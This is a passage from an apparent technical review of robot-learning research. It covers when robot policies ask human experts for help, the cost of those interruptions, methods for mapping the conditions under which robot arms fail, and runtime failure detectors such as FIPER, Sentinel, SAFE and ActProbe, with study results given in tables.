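The discount factor could explain this second problem, because it can make a certain but distant success look riskier than an uncertain one nearby. Suppose γ is 0.99. A robot certain to succeed in 100 steps has a Q of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, and a risk of 0.63. A robot ten steps from the goal with a 50% chance of success has a Q of 0.45 and a risk of 0.55.

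Only one person operated the robot in each task, so the classifier may have learned that person's habits. Liu and colleagues also note that mistakes in these slow tasks are relatively easy to correct by remote control.

### Queries during reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent can also learn from reward between queries, so it may eventually outperform the expert it asks. In *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues presented a method called Active DQN and tested two rules for deciding when the agent should ask during training.

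One rule uses ten estimates of the Q-values. It turns each estimate into a probability for every action, with higher probabilities for actions with higher Q-values, and measures how much the ten sets of probabilities differ. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

U = H(average of the πₖ) − average of the H(πₖ)

where πₖ is the set of probabilities from estimate k and H is entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely.

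Suppose two estimates each assign values to two actions. If one assigns 1 and 0 and the other assigns 0 and 1, U is 0.11. If one assigns 0.5 and 0.4 and the other assigns 0.4 and 0.5, U is only 0.001. The estimates rank the actions differently in both cases, but in the second the choice hardly matters, so a query would be wasted.

The other rule uses a single network with random noise in its last layer. Training adjusts the amount of noise, and the agent asks a person when the noise causes high variance in the Q-value of its preferred action.

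Under both rules, the agent asks the expert for help when its current uncertainty is higher than in a set share of recent steps, so the threshold is not fixed. Each query gives it five expert actions in a row. The experts were networks saved partway through training, and their average scores were too low to count as solving the tasks.

These are the median numbers of training steps needed to solve four simulated control tasks. Within each task, the agents that asked all had the same query budget:

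| Network and queries | Cart-Pole | Acrobot | Mountain Car | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten estimates, no queries | 8,000 | 57,000 | 210,000 | 260,000 |
| Ten estimates, random queries | 7,500 | 31,000 | 100,000 | 217,500 |
| Ten estimates, divergence rule | 7,000 | 25,000 | 85,000 | 205,000 |
| Noisy network, no queries | 13,000 | 114,000 | 190,000 | 355,000 |
| Noisy network, random queries | 10,000 | 55,000 | 170,000 | 160,000 |
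| Noisy network, variance rule | 9,500 | 8,000 | 230,000 | 47,500 |

With ten estimates, most of the benefit came from having an expert at all, since asking the expert at random gave between 50% and 88% of the divergence rule's improvement. The variance rule was far better than random queries in Acrobot and Lunar Lander, but in Mountain Car it was worse than not asking.

The kind of mistake the expert made also mattered. In Lunar Lander, agents learned well from a mediocre but consistent expert, but did worse with an excellent expert who took a random action 40% of the time. Chen and colleagues think people are more like the consistent expert, though they did not test this. The results measure only how fast the agents learned, not whether they asked in states where they would otherwise have failed.

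### An expert the policy never trained with

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, test a harder case, in which the policy is fixed and has never worked with an expert. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, has 19 simulated environments: three grid worlds, 11 video games and five robot arm tasks. The policy has mastered one version of the task and then faces another that it handles badly. The expert is a second policy trained by reinforcement learning on the new version in the grid worlds and games, and a hand-written program in the arm tasks.

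A separate rule determines whether the policy or the expert acts at each step, including when control returns to the policy. Each step the expert takes carries a penalty of α times the expert's average reward per step, so when α is 1, having the expert act at every step earns about zero. The final score combines results for several values of α, since users differ in how much they mind being asked.

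Such a rule needs a threshold, but no expert is available while tuning it. Danesh and colleagues therefore tune it on the original tasks. They train a deliberately weak policy on a few of these tasks, use the real policy as its expert, and choose the threshold that works best for this pair. The method requires a rough estimate of how badly the real policy will do on the new tasks, so that the weak policy can be made about equally bad.

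The comparison covered 23 methods. Some ask a person when the policy's action probabilities show low confidence, and others when the observation looks unfamiliar. No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, at a rate chosen in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced each part of the process in turn. Choosing the threshold with the real expert and the new tasks made little difference in most environments, so the rehearsal was usually good enough. Replacing the whole rule with one trained by reinforcement learning on the new tasks improved the results substantially in ten environments, so a single confidence or unfamiliarity score was too simple a basis for deciding who should act. The better rule isn't available in practice because training it requires the expert.

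The trained rules also did better in 15 environments when they received the raw observation instead of only the policy's internal activity and action probabilities. A policy trained to act alone apparently doesn't represent its own weaknesses in an easily usable form. This is a problem for any method that uses only the policy's confidence to decide when to ask.

### Choosing which failure to demonstrate

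Most of these methods ask about whichever failure comes up first. If a robot fails in the same way ten times, the person may have to demonstrate the same correction ten times while rarer failures get no attention. *DISEIL* (Khanal, Kumar A V and Rana, 2026) lets the policy practise first, then chooses which failure to correct and where the demonstration should start.

DISEIL marks the first step in each failed run where an error measure for the policy's actions rises above a threshold and stays there. It describes that step with six numbers: two for the object's position, two for its angle, one for its distance from the gripper, and one for how much of the run has passed. It then groups similar failures and picks one of the largest groups, favouring more serious errors and groups unlike those it has already corrected.

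Two language models describe the failures and write a request for a demonstration. A program checks that the arm can reach the proposed starting position and that the policy can't already succeed from there. If the request fails the check, the model tries again without using any of the expert's time.

Khanal and colleagues tested DISEIL with policies that learned by imitation on five simulated tasks, each in two versions, with exact states or images as input. With 20 demonstrations, DISEIL had the highest average success rate in all ten settings, with one tie, but its lead over the next best method averaged only 2.8 percentage points. In three settings tested with different budgets, the lead was 9.1 points with ten demonstrations and 2.8 with 40. With enough demonstrations, even poorly chosen ones will eventually cover most kinds of failure.

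The grouping appears to matter more than the language models. Replacing the grouping with a rule that always picks the failure with the largest error reduced the success rate by 4.4 points, while removing any other component reduced it by 0.7 to 2.4 points. These figures come from a single run in each of three settings.

A person gave the demonstrations only in the simplest task, a 5-by-5 grid, and programs gave them in the others. In the grid task, DISEIL led by 5.6 points with exact states and 2.2 with images. The budget limits the number of demonstrations rather than the time they take. DISEIL's demonstrations start earlier in the run than those of other methods, so each may take longer, but Khanal and colleagues did not measure how much longer.

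### What a query costs a person

Counting queries leaves out the time it takes to stop one activity and start another. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of takeovers, I is the average number of actions in each, and L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, measured in steps.

On the ring task, if switching takes no time, SafeDAgger takes about 20 steps of the person's time per run and ThriftyDAgger about 44. If each switch takes 50 steps, SafeDAgger takes 214 and ThriftyDAgger 88. SafeDAgger therefore takes less of the person's time when L is below about eight steps, and ThriftyDAgger takes less when L is above that. L is close to zero for a program and may be large for a person who is busy with something else.

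Hoque and colleagues tested this with ten people, who each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. Between requests for help, participants played a card game in which they had to remember the positions of matching pairs. With HG-DAgger, they watched the robots all the time and did not play. These are the averages per session:

| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
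|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

SafeDAgger, which had reduced queries when a program answered them, interrupted people most and completed the fewest tasks. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed three times as many tasks and people found almost twice as many pairs. Watching constantly did not make up for a worse query rule, perhaps because it is hard to follow three robots at once. The study doesn't show how people respond after hours with a robot that rarely asks for help, because the sessions lasted only 350 steps and the robots needed help often.

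ThriftyDAgger loses almost all its advantage over SafeDAgger when the budget counts only demonstrations. Khanal and colleagues gave each method 20 demonstrations, mostly from programs, and the average success rate over the ten settings was 86.8% for ThriftyDAgger and 86.5% for SafeDAgger. The tasks were different, but the comparison suggests that the timing and length of interruptions explain much of ThriftyDAgger's benefit to people.

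The methods also differ in who answered the queries and how much they had to watch:

| Method | Who answered in the tests | Constant watching |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | A program, later ten people | No |
| HG-DAgger | People | Yes |
| FIRE | A person | Yes, to catch missed failures |
| ThriftyDAgger | People | No |
| Liu and colleagues' monitor | One person per task | In the first round |
| Active DQN | Programs | No |
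| YRC-Bench | Programs | No |
| DISEIL | A person in one task, programs in four | No |

The evidence that asking selectively frees people for other work comes mainly from one study with ten participants. In that study, a robot that needed help could wait until the person was ready, and FIRE also relies on being able to stop the arm safely. A car in traffic often can't stop and wait, so it has to ask early enough for the driver to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel.

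## Mapping the start conditions under which a robot arm fails

The person supervising a robot arm usually also places the objects before each run, so they can choose where the run starts. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows why this choice matters, using a policy that puts a square nut on a peg in a simulator, with 50 runs from each of 80 start positions. The policy succeeded in 86% of runs, but the 20 hardest positions accounted for 94.8% of the failures. It failed in about 53% of runs from those positions and about 1% of runs from the other 60.

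If all 80 positions had been equally hard, chance would have put only about 36% of the failures in the worst quarter. The training data covered the range evenly, so the hard region wasn't short of data. However, the figure comes from only the training run with the highest success rate of the three.

In this section, a failure state is a start condition from which the arm is likely to fail. The last study is an exception because it restarts runs from partway through. Most of the policies were trained by imitation learning.

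### Returning to failures and filling the gaps

Mulligan is a method for choosing the starts of supervised runs:

1. The operator records 100 demonstrations from evenly spread starts, and the policy trains on them.
2. The policy attempts 50 runs from new starts without help.
3. The operator returns to the exact starts where the policy failed, beginning with the failures that happened earliest in the task. These normally take up at most half of the next batch of supervised runs.
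4. Each remaining run starts at the point furthest from all the starts used so far. For example, if earlier runs started at 0, 2 and 10 cm along a line, the next one starts at 6 cm.
5. The operator takes over when the policy goes wrong, and the policy retrains on the human actions from successful runs.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat. Step 3 concentrates on known failures, while step 4 looks for hard regions that no run has reached yet.

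A correction may teach the policy to recover from a failure but not to avoid it, as when the arm drops a pen and the operator picks it up again. In such cases the operator also resets the scene and demonstrates the whole task from the same start conditions.

The policy learned by imitation, but in later rounds a second network, trained by reinforcement learning on all runs including failures, estimated the Q-values of several proposed movements and the arm carried out the best one. The researchers tested the method on a real Franka arm with three tasks: inserting a pen into a holder with about 1 mm of clearance, putting a nut on a peg, and pressing a rope into two clips. The comparison was HG-DAgger with the same number of supervised runs from random starts. These are the success rates after the last round, from 50 runs each:

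| Task | HG-DAgger, random starts | Mulligan's starts | Mulligan's starts and Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 42% | 64% | 76% |
| Nut | 62% | 70% | 72% |
| Rope | 18% | 28% | 34% |

The full method led by 34, 10 and 16 percentage points, but only its lead on the pen task is too large to be easily explained by chance. The evidence for Mulligan's starts is stronger when all rounds are combined. Without the Q-values, they raised success by 12, 11 and 6 points, and chance is unlikely to explain any of these gains.

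The operator's work can differ even when the number of runs is the same. Mulligan's training data contained 8% to 28% more human-controlled movement because of the extra demonstrations. Ankile and colleagues logged the operators' hours for only one session, in which 200 runs of the rope task took about 5.2 hours. That is about 94 seconds per run, and the arm was carrying out the task for only a third of that time.

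In the simulated nut task, about half of the total improvement over random starts came from spreading the starts evenly, which requires no information about failures. One round of random starts led to 85.7% success, evenly spread starts to 89.6%, Mulligan's starts to 92.7%, and Mulligan's starts with the extra demonstrations to 93.5%.

In the real pen and nut tasks, the hardest starts had the object close to the robot's base and pointing towards it. From such a start, the arm has to turn the nut with one finger before grasping it. This description could be useful to an engineer, but 50 test runs per round give only a rough map. With one run per start, the engineer can't tell a position where the policy always fails from one where it failed by chance.

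### An agent that changes the scene

Object positions are easy to list and measure, but a policy may also fail because of the lighting, the colour of the table or an unfamiliar object. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024), first released as RoboFail, trains a reinforcement learning agent to find changes like these that make a policy fail.

In the simpler version, the agent chooses from a list of changes. It might turn the table black, then halve the light, and continue until the policy under test fails. It receives a positive reward for a failure and a negative one for a success. After training, the agent's probability of choosing change a serves as a measure of how likely that change is to cause a failure:

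P(a) = exp(f(a)) / Σ exp(f(b))

Here f(a) is the network's score for change a, and the sum covers every change b on the list.

These probabilities add up to 1, so they can rank the changes but don't give failure rates. If a policy fails under all 20 changes, each may get a probability of about 5%. If it fails under only one change, and only in a third of runs, that change may get nearly 100%. A tester still has to run the policy to find out how often it fails.

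The fuller version also covers changes that aren't on the list. A network turns an image of the scene and a short description into 512 numbers, which act as coordinates. Training on labelled runs moves two runs closer together if they had the same outcome and further apart if they didn't. The agent then searches this space, taking the outcome at each point from the nearest labelled run, so the search needs no new robot runs.

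The researchers tested the rankings on 500 pairs of simulated runs, each with one success and one failure. For policies trained by imitation, RoboMD gave the failure the higher risk in 81% of pairs on average over three tasks. GPT-4o did so in 54% after seeing five examples, barely better than guessing. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning on recorded data, RoboMD's accuracy was between 62% and 73% on four tasks.

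For 21 changes the agent had not seen in training, accuracy ranged from 61% to 80%, depending on the task and policy. In a very small test on a real UR5e arm, RoboMD correctly ranked four objects by difficulty, including one it had not seen. A random ranking would be correct one time in 24.

The failures RoboMD found were useful for retraining one simulated policy on one task, lifting a cube. Training on the failures it ranked highest improved the policy from 67.9% to 92.8%. Training on all known failures took about seven times as much data and improved it only to 85.5%.

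The search's main weakness is its reliance on the labelled runs. If a new kind of failure looks similar to a run that succeeded, the agent will treat it as safe. A failure predictor has the same problem when the finished agent's failures don't resemble earlier ones.

### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predict the effect of a change without any failed runs to learn from, and they checked the predictions much more thoroughly on hardware. The method works as follows:

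1. An image editing model alters photographs from the start of ordinary runs, for example by adding a person next to the table. A second model picks the best of four edits or rejects them all.
2. The policy's network processes each edited photograph. The method compares the network's internal activity with its activity for the most similar training photographs.
3. If the difference is above a threshold, the photograph counts as abnormal.
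4. The predicted success rate is 1 minus the share of abnormal photographs.

The threshold is set so that the share of photographs that count as abnormal in ordinary conditions equals the policy's failure rate in those conditions. For a policy that normally succeeds 65% of the time, 35% of the unedited photographs therefore count as abnormal. If 90 of 100 photographs count as abnormal after an edit, the predicted success rate is 10%.

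Two policies were tested on a real Kuka arm. Both had learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations produced by a motion planner. The tests covered 12 changes to the setup: three colours of light, three colours of table background, four objects that partly blocked the view, a person standing near the table, and a different table height. They took more than 500 runs, with at least 20 for each combination of policy and change.

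The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between predicted and real success rates were 0.8 and 0.7. For the first policy, the method correctly predicted that a new table height would lower the success rate far more than having a person nearby. Changing the height by a few centimetres reduced success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference.

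The paper describes an error of 19 points as roughly within the noise of 20 runs, which seems generous. Perfect predictions would still differ from the results of 20 runs by up to about 9 points on average. The first policy's error is close to that, but the second's is about twice as large.

Better editing might not reduce the errors much, since they were 20 and 21 points even with real photographs of the changed scenes, although there were only about 20 photographs per change. The assumption that an unfamiliar scene leads to failure is probably the bigger problem.

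Majumdar and colleagues then collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where predicted performance was worst. After retraining, the first policy's success rate in those conditions was two to seven times as high. It also rose in the other lighting and background conditions, where they had collected no new data.

The method can't detect a change that the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object that looks the same. It may also miss failures in familiar scenes. The simulated nut policy had as much training data per unit of area in the hard region as elsewhere, so a measure of unfamiliarity might not have singled out that region.

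### Can a learned simulator replace the robot?

A photograph shows only the start of a run, while a world model could simulate all of it. Researchers have used world models to choose which start conditions to test on simulated cars and humanoids, but they still ran the agent to confirm each failure. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether world models are accurate enough to replace that check.

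The test compared seven world models, which are models that generate video. The policy chooses its actions from a generated image, and the world model generates the images that follow. The main reference was RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of a two-armed robot, so these results don't measure agreement with real hardware. The test used 20 tasks and five policies, three of which were versions of one model trained on different amounts of recorded data. Each policy ran 50 times per task.

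The first measure compares success rates. If x₁ to x₅ are the five policies' success rates on a task in the reference simulator and y₁ to y₅ are their success rates in the world model, the correlation is

r = Σ(xⱼ − x̄)(yⱼ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xⱼ − x̄)² × Σ(yⱼ − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The final score is the average of r over the tasks.

The second measure uses the same formula to compare where in the task the policies fail. Two experts marked the stage, such as grasping or placing, at which each failed run went wrong, and a third settled disagreements. For each stage, x and y are now the shares of all runs that failed there. The score is the average over each task's stages and then over the tasks.

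A made-up example shows how different the two scores can be:

| Share of runs that fail | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy D | Policy E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, grasping | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Reference, placing | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| World model, grasping | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| World model, placing | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |

Each policy has the same success rate in both, so the first score is a perfect 1. But the world model swaps the two kinds of failure, so the second score is −1. An engineer who relied on this model would try to fix policy E's placing when the problem was its grasping.

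In the experiment, DW05 was the best world model for success rates, with a correlation of 0.597, but its correlation for the stage of failure was only 0.052. No model scored above 0.095 on stages. When the researchers repeated the reference runs, the correlations were 0.942 for success rates and 0.903 for stages, so random variation between runs explains little of the gap. In one task, a policy failed while grasping a small block in 66% of reference runs and while placing a block in 16%. In a world model called DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%.

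In a separate test, the researchers looked for pairs of similar scenes that differed only in an object's position, angle or size, but where a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. For example, moving a cup by 4 cm reduced one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. After choosing 60 pairs, they measured the reference success rates again with new runs.

The world models understated the size of the change in 95.2% of comparisons and were often wrong about its direction. The best model for each kind of change identified the harder scene in 69% of pairs for position, 59% for angle and 76% for size. Repeated reference runs agreed in at least 95% of pairs. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20° reduced the success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points.

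Results were worse in LIBERO, a simulator of a single arm, where no model identified the harder scene in more than 18% of pairs. Picking a scene at random would score higher, because a prediction of no change counts as wrong and some models predicted failure in both scenes.

All the pairs came from places where the success rate changes sharply, so the test can't show how often a world model predicts a sharp change that doesn't exist. But when most failures come from a small region, a world model that understates the changes at the region's edge could miss it altogether. A world model might help a tester decide what to try first, but the tester still needs the robot or a conventional simulator to find out where the policy fails.

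### Restarting from the moment of failure

A conventional simulator can also save the exact state in which a run went wrong and start another policy from it. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this to test whether retraining on human takeovers helps a policy recover from its own mistakes.

The dataset contains 629 failures of one policy, which had learned by imitation to do household tasks with a simulated arm. The exact moment a failure began is often unclear, so an annotator marked a short interval for each one. For each of the 245 training failures, a person took over at ten random moments within the interval and tried to finish the task. In the other 384 failures, which were for testing, every policy restarted from the midpoint of the interval.

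Further training alone might improve a policy, so the researchers also trained one version on its old demonstrations for the same number of updates. The table shows how often each version recovered from 240 of the test failures, with three attempts at each, and how often it succeeded from normal starts:

| Training | Recovered from failure | Succeeded from normal starts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 22.2% | 43.9% |
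| More training on old demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
| Human recoveries | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Recoveries and old demonstrations | 45.3% | 27.5% |
| Recoveries and failures, weighted by estimated value | 53.5% | 19.7% |

The original policy recovered in 22% of attempts, so a state taken from a failed run doesn't always lead to failure again. Training on human recoveries more than doubled this rate, and the comparison with old demonstrations shows that the improvement did not come from the extra training itself. Weighting the data with offline reinforcement learning made no clear difference.

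Retraining improved recovery but lowered the success rate from normal starts by 30 percentage points. A tester who measured only recovery would have considered the retraining a success. The success rate fell partly because the policy copied the slow movements of a person using a hand controller and often ran out of time. Adding the old demonstrations reduced the loss to 16.5 points, but this advantage almost disappeared under a stricter time limit.

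This problem did not occur in Mulligan's tests, where success from ordinary starts improved. That may be because its training data included full demonstrations and runs from across the whole range, but the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

Li and colleagues point out that they studied one policy, one operator and one training run per method, all in simulation. They also didn't test whether the person's time would have been better spent on new demonstrations. The recoveries took 14 hours of active control, and marking the failures took another 5.4 hours.

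## Alarms during a run on robot arms

Most of the policies in this section learned from demonstrations, and in one study reinforcement learning then improved the policy. A map of difficult start conditions can't predict every failure, because some problems only appear later. For example, one robot arm had to fold a rope into a pretzel shape. If the researchers had turned the rope about its own axis, it sprang back after the arm laid it down, and the first camera image didn't show this.

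An alarm during the run can catch such problems if it goes off in time to stop the robot or call a person. A failure state here is one from which the run is likely to fail. The tests took place in simulators and on real robots.

### Two warning signs

The rope task comes from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025). Their detector, FIPER, needs no examples of failure. It raises an alarm only when both the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's planned actions are uncertain.

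FIPER measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation, a technique that researchers first used to make reinforcement learning agents explore. One network has random weights that never change. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. The outputs are arbitrary, so the second network can match them only for observations similar to those it has trained on. The score for observation o is

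‖f(o) − g(o)‖

where g is the fixed network and f the trained one. The randomised priors in the driving studies also rely on fixed random networks, but this method doesn't need an ensemble. Both networks receive the policy's own compressed version of the camera images, which leaves out many details that don't affect its actions. Using the raw images worked much worse.

The second score measures uncertainty about what to do. The policies in these tests are generative, so they can output different actions each time they process the same observation. They output a "chunk" of 8 or 16 future actions, and the robot carries out the first few before the policy plans again. At each decision, FIPER samples 30 to 256 chunks and divides the space around the gripper into cells. For each future step, it calculates the entropy

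−Σ p_c log₂ p_c

where p_c is the share of samples that put the gripper in cell c. It then adds up the entropies for all steps in the chunk.

Variance would be misleading here because a task can have several good solutions. Suppose 16 of 32 samples pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left of its centre and the other 16 pass it 10 cm to the right. The entropy is 1 bit and the standard deviation is 10 cm. If the samples are spread evenly across the 20 cm in between, each in its own cell, the entropy is 5 bits but the standard deviation is only about 6 cm. The variance is higher when the samples form two clear routes than when they show no clear plan.

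FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent decisions, so one odd image is less likely to set off the alarm.

### Setting a threshold from successful runs

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold using only successful runs. With 50 of them and a target of at most 5% false alarms, it works as follows:

1. Record the highest score in each run.
2. Sort the 50 peak scores from smallest to largest.
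3. Multiply 51 by 0.95, which gives 48.45, and round up to 49.
4. Use the 49th smallest peak as the threshold.

If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/51, or 3.9%.

This does not limit how many failures the detector misses. A detector that output random numbers would also meet the target, but it would catch only about 4% of failures.

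The guarantee also requires enough runs. With ten successful runs, the same calculation would set the threshold at the 11th smallest of ten peaks, which doesn't exist. Even a threshold at the highest peak allows false alarms in 1 of 11 runs, or 9%. Römer and colleagues had only ten successful runs for each of their real tasks.

Scores often rise and fall in a regular way during a run, so a single threshold may be too high at the start. A conformal band instead sets the threshold at each point in the run to the average score plus a margin wide enough that most successful runs stay below the threshold throughout.

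FIPER did best with a simpler threshold that treats each time step separately. This threshold doesn't guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate for a whole run, because false alarms at individual steps add up.

### Five tasks

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. To cause failures, they changed the sizes of objects, the positions of targets, the rope or the starting position of the chair. The alarm time is the average for the failures FIPER caught, as a share of the time limit:

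| Task | Test runs | Failures caught | Successes wrongly flagged | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 400 | 75% | 43% | 32% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 84% | 38% | 28% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 300 | 98% | 56% | 32% |
| Folding a rope (real) | 20 | 100% | 30% | 33% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 20 | 100% | 7% | 27% |
| Average | | 91% | 35% | 30% |

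Catching 91% of failures without having seen any is impressive, but 35% of successes are flagged too, so if a policy rarely fails, almost every alarm would be false. The results on the real robots are less certain. The rope task had only ten failures, and a detector that catches three quarters of failures would catch all ten about 5% of the time.

The alarm times are given as percentages of the time limit, which makes them look earlier than they are because many runs finish well before the limit. In the chair task, the limit is 22 steps but the average run takes eight, so an alarm at 27% of the limit comes at about step six. For every method they compared, the researchers also chose the window lengths and threshold type that did best on these same five tasks, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the individual figures.

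Requiring both warning signs made a large difference:

| Threshold | Both signs: caught | Both signs: wrongly flagged | Either sign: caught | Either sign: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each time step | 91% | 35% | 100% | 95% |
| Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 98% | 82% |
| Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 93% | 57% |

When FIPER combined its alarm conditions with "or" instead of "and", it caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successes, so its alarms were almost useless. The conformal thresholds reduced false alarms but missed many more failures, and their alarms came later, at about 46% of the time limit.

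Even the conformal thresholds missed their targets of 1% to 10%. One reason is that many test runs took place under changed conditions, which the conformal guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers also used the same successful runs to train the novelty network and set the thresholds, although the guarantee requires separate runs for each.

### Improbable observations and harmless novelty

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* presents FAIL-Detect, which can use any of several scores with a conformal band. The preferred score estimates how improbable an observation is. A network learns to transform observations from successful runs into noise with a standard normal distribution. For a new observation, the network outputs a list of numbers z, and the score is the sum of their squares, ‖z‖².

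If z contains 128 numbers and the transformation works perfectly, the score for familiar observations averages 128, with a standard deviation of 16. A score of 250 would therefore be a strong sign that the observation is unfamiliar.

When Römer and colleagues ran their own version of this score on their five tasks, it caught 55% of failures and flagged 16% of successes. Its balanced accuracy was 0.92 on the chair task but 0.55 on the T-shaped block task, barely better than guessing.

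An unfamiliar observation may be harmless. In one of FAIL-Detect's tests, a robot had to clean up a spill with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. It sometimes succeeded, and an alarm in those runs would have been false.

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) had two simulated robots close boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The robots' policy succeeded in 41% of runs. The researchers tried three detectors that measured only how similar the robots' observations were to those in earlier successful runs. All three raised false alarms in every run that succeeded.

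### Changing plans and confident mistakes

Agia and colleagues proposed a detector called Sentinel, which checks whether the policy keeps changing its plan. If the policy plans 16 actions and the robot carries out eight, the last eight actions of the old plan cover the same period as the first eight of the new one. Sentinel samples many versions of both plans, measures how much the two sets differ over this period, and adds up the differences during the run.

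In the box-closing task, this consistency check caught 99% of failures and flagged 6% of successes. But it can miss a robot that confidently puts an object in the wrong place, because the robot may never change its plan. In tests where most failures were of this kind, the check caught only 44%.

Sentinel therefore also sends a video of the run so far to a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that interprets images and text. The model also receives a task description, the elapsed time and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making enough progress. Using both checks raised the share of failures caught from 44% to 93% and added about 7 percentage points to the false alarm rate.

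The model needs video to make this judgement. Agia found that GPT-4o was useless with a single picture but correctly accepted 91% of successful box-closing runs when given video. Its answers took an average of 14 seconds, which may be acceptable when a robot is stuck but is too slow when the robot is about to hit something.

Agia and colleagues then tested Sentinel on a real robot pushing a chair under a table, with ten successful and ten failed runs:

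| Detector | Failures caught | Successes wrongly flagged | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Either one | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

Sentinel raised an alarm when either of its checks did. The same rule ruined FIPER's results, but it worked for Sentinel because each check rarely gave a false alarm on its own.

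The consistency check may partly have been detecting long runs. Its balanced accuracy on the T-shaped block was above 0.9 in the original paper, but only 0.71 when Römer and colleagues tested it on recordings from the same study, adding up the differences over the last 15 decisions instead of the whole run. Failed runs often continue until the time limit, so a running total has longer to grow even if the robot behaves no more erratically. Römer and colleagues found that running totals detected failures late, mainly for this reason.

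They also found that the check works less well when there are several good ways to do a task. Before the robot commits to a route around an obstacle, some sampled plans may pass it on one side and some on the other. Afterwards they all pass on the same side, and the check counts this as a change of plan.

### Reading the policy's internal activity

The detectors described so far use only successful runs. *SAFE* (2025) also uses failed runs to train a detector that can work on tasks it has never seen. The detector monitors vision-language-action models, large policies that receive camera images and a written instruction and can attempt many different tasks.

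SAFE reads the activity of the policy's last layer before the output. In the simpler of its two versions, a small network gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the detector adds up the scores as the run continues. Training raises the scores in failed runs and lowers them in successful ones. The labels record only whether each run succeeded, so nobody has to mark when the failure began.

The researchers tested SAFE with three policies in simulation and held back some tasks from the detector's training. These are the average ROC-AUCs over four combinations of policy and simulator:

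| Detector | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simpler version | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE, version with a memory | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| FAIL-Detect's density score | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Random network distillation | 0.75 | 0.66 |

SAFE was only slightly better than the density score on familiar tasks, but it lost much less accuracy on unseen tasks. The researchers had adapted the last two methods to learn from failures too, so SAFE's advantage did not come from extra data.

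SAFE's simpler version also had the highest ROC-AUC on a real Franka arm, including on unseen tasks. But for this test, SAFE collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, a total of 390 failed runs. Collecting that many failures is practical when a failure means a dropped pot, but not when it could injure someone. The monitor that learned from human takeovers reduces this danger, because the person intervenes before the failure is complete.

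SAFE takes less than a millisecond to read the network's internal activity, whereas producing ten action samples instead of one made two of the policies 1.5 and 2.2 times slower. However, SAFE requires access to the network's internals, which the owner of a commercial policy may not provide.

### Reading only the actions

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the actions alone are enough to raise an alarm. Its detector computes two numbers from each new chunk of planned actions. The first is the average squared difference between the old and new plans where they overlap. For example, if the old plan put the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 cm and the new one puts it at 10, 15 and 18 cm, the differences are 0, 3 and 4 and the average square is 8.3. The second measures the overall size of the planned actions, because large corrections often precede a failure.

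A small network combines these numbers with the elapsed time and a numerical summary of the instruction. Its memory lets it respond to gradual as well as sudden changes. Like SAFE, it learns from both successful and failed runs.

Huang and colleagues compared the detectors using only the first quarter of each run, when an alarm would be most useful. Averaging their simulation results gives these ROC-AUCs:

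| Detector | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| SAFE, simpler version | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| FAIL-Detect's density score | 0.69 | 0.61 |

ActProbe's main advantage was again on unseen tasks. The researchers think the policy's internal activity mixes information about its behaviour with details of the scene, so SAFE may learn what failure looks like in particular scenes. In a separate comparison on one policy, FIPER scored 0.71 on unseen tasks and ActProbe scored 0.72, but FIPER had to sample many chunks at each decision.

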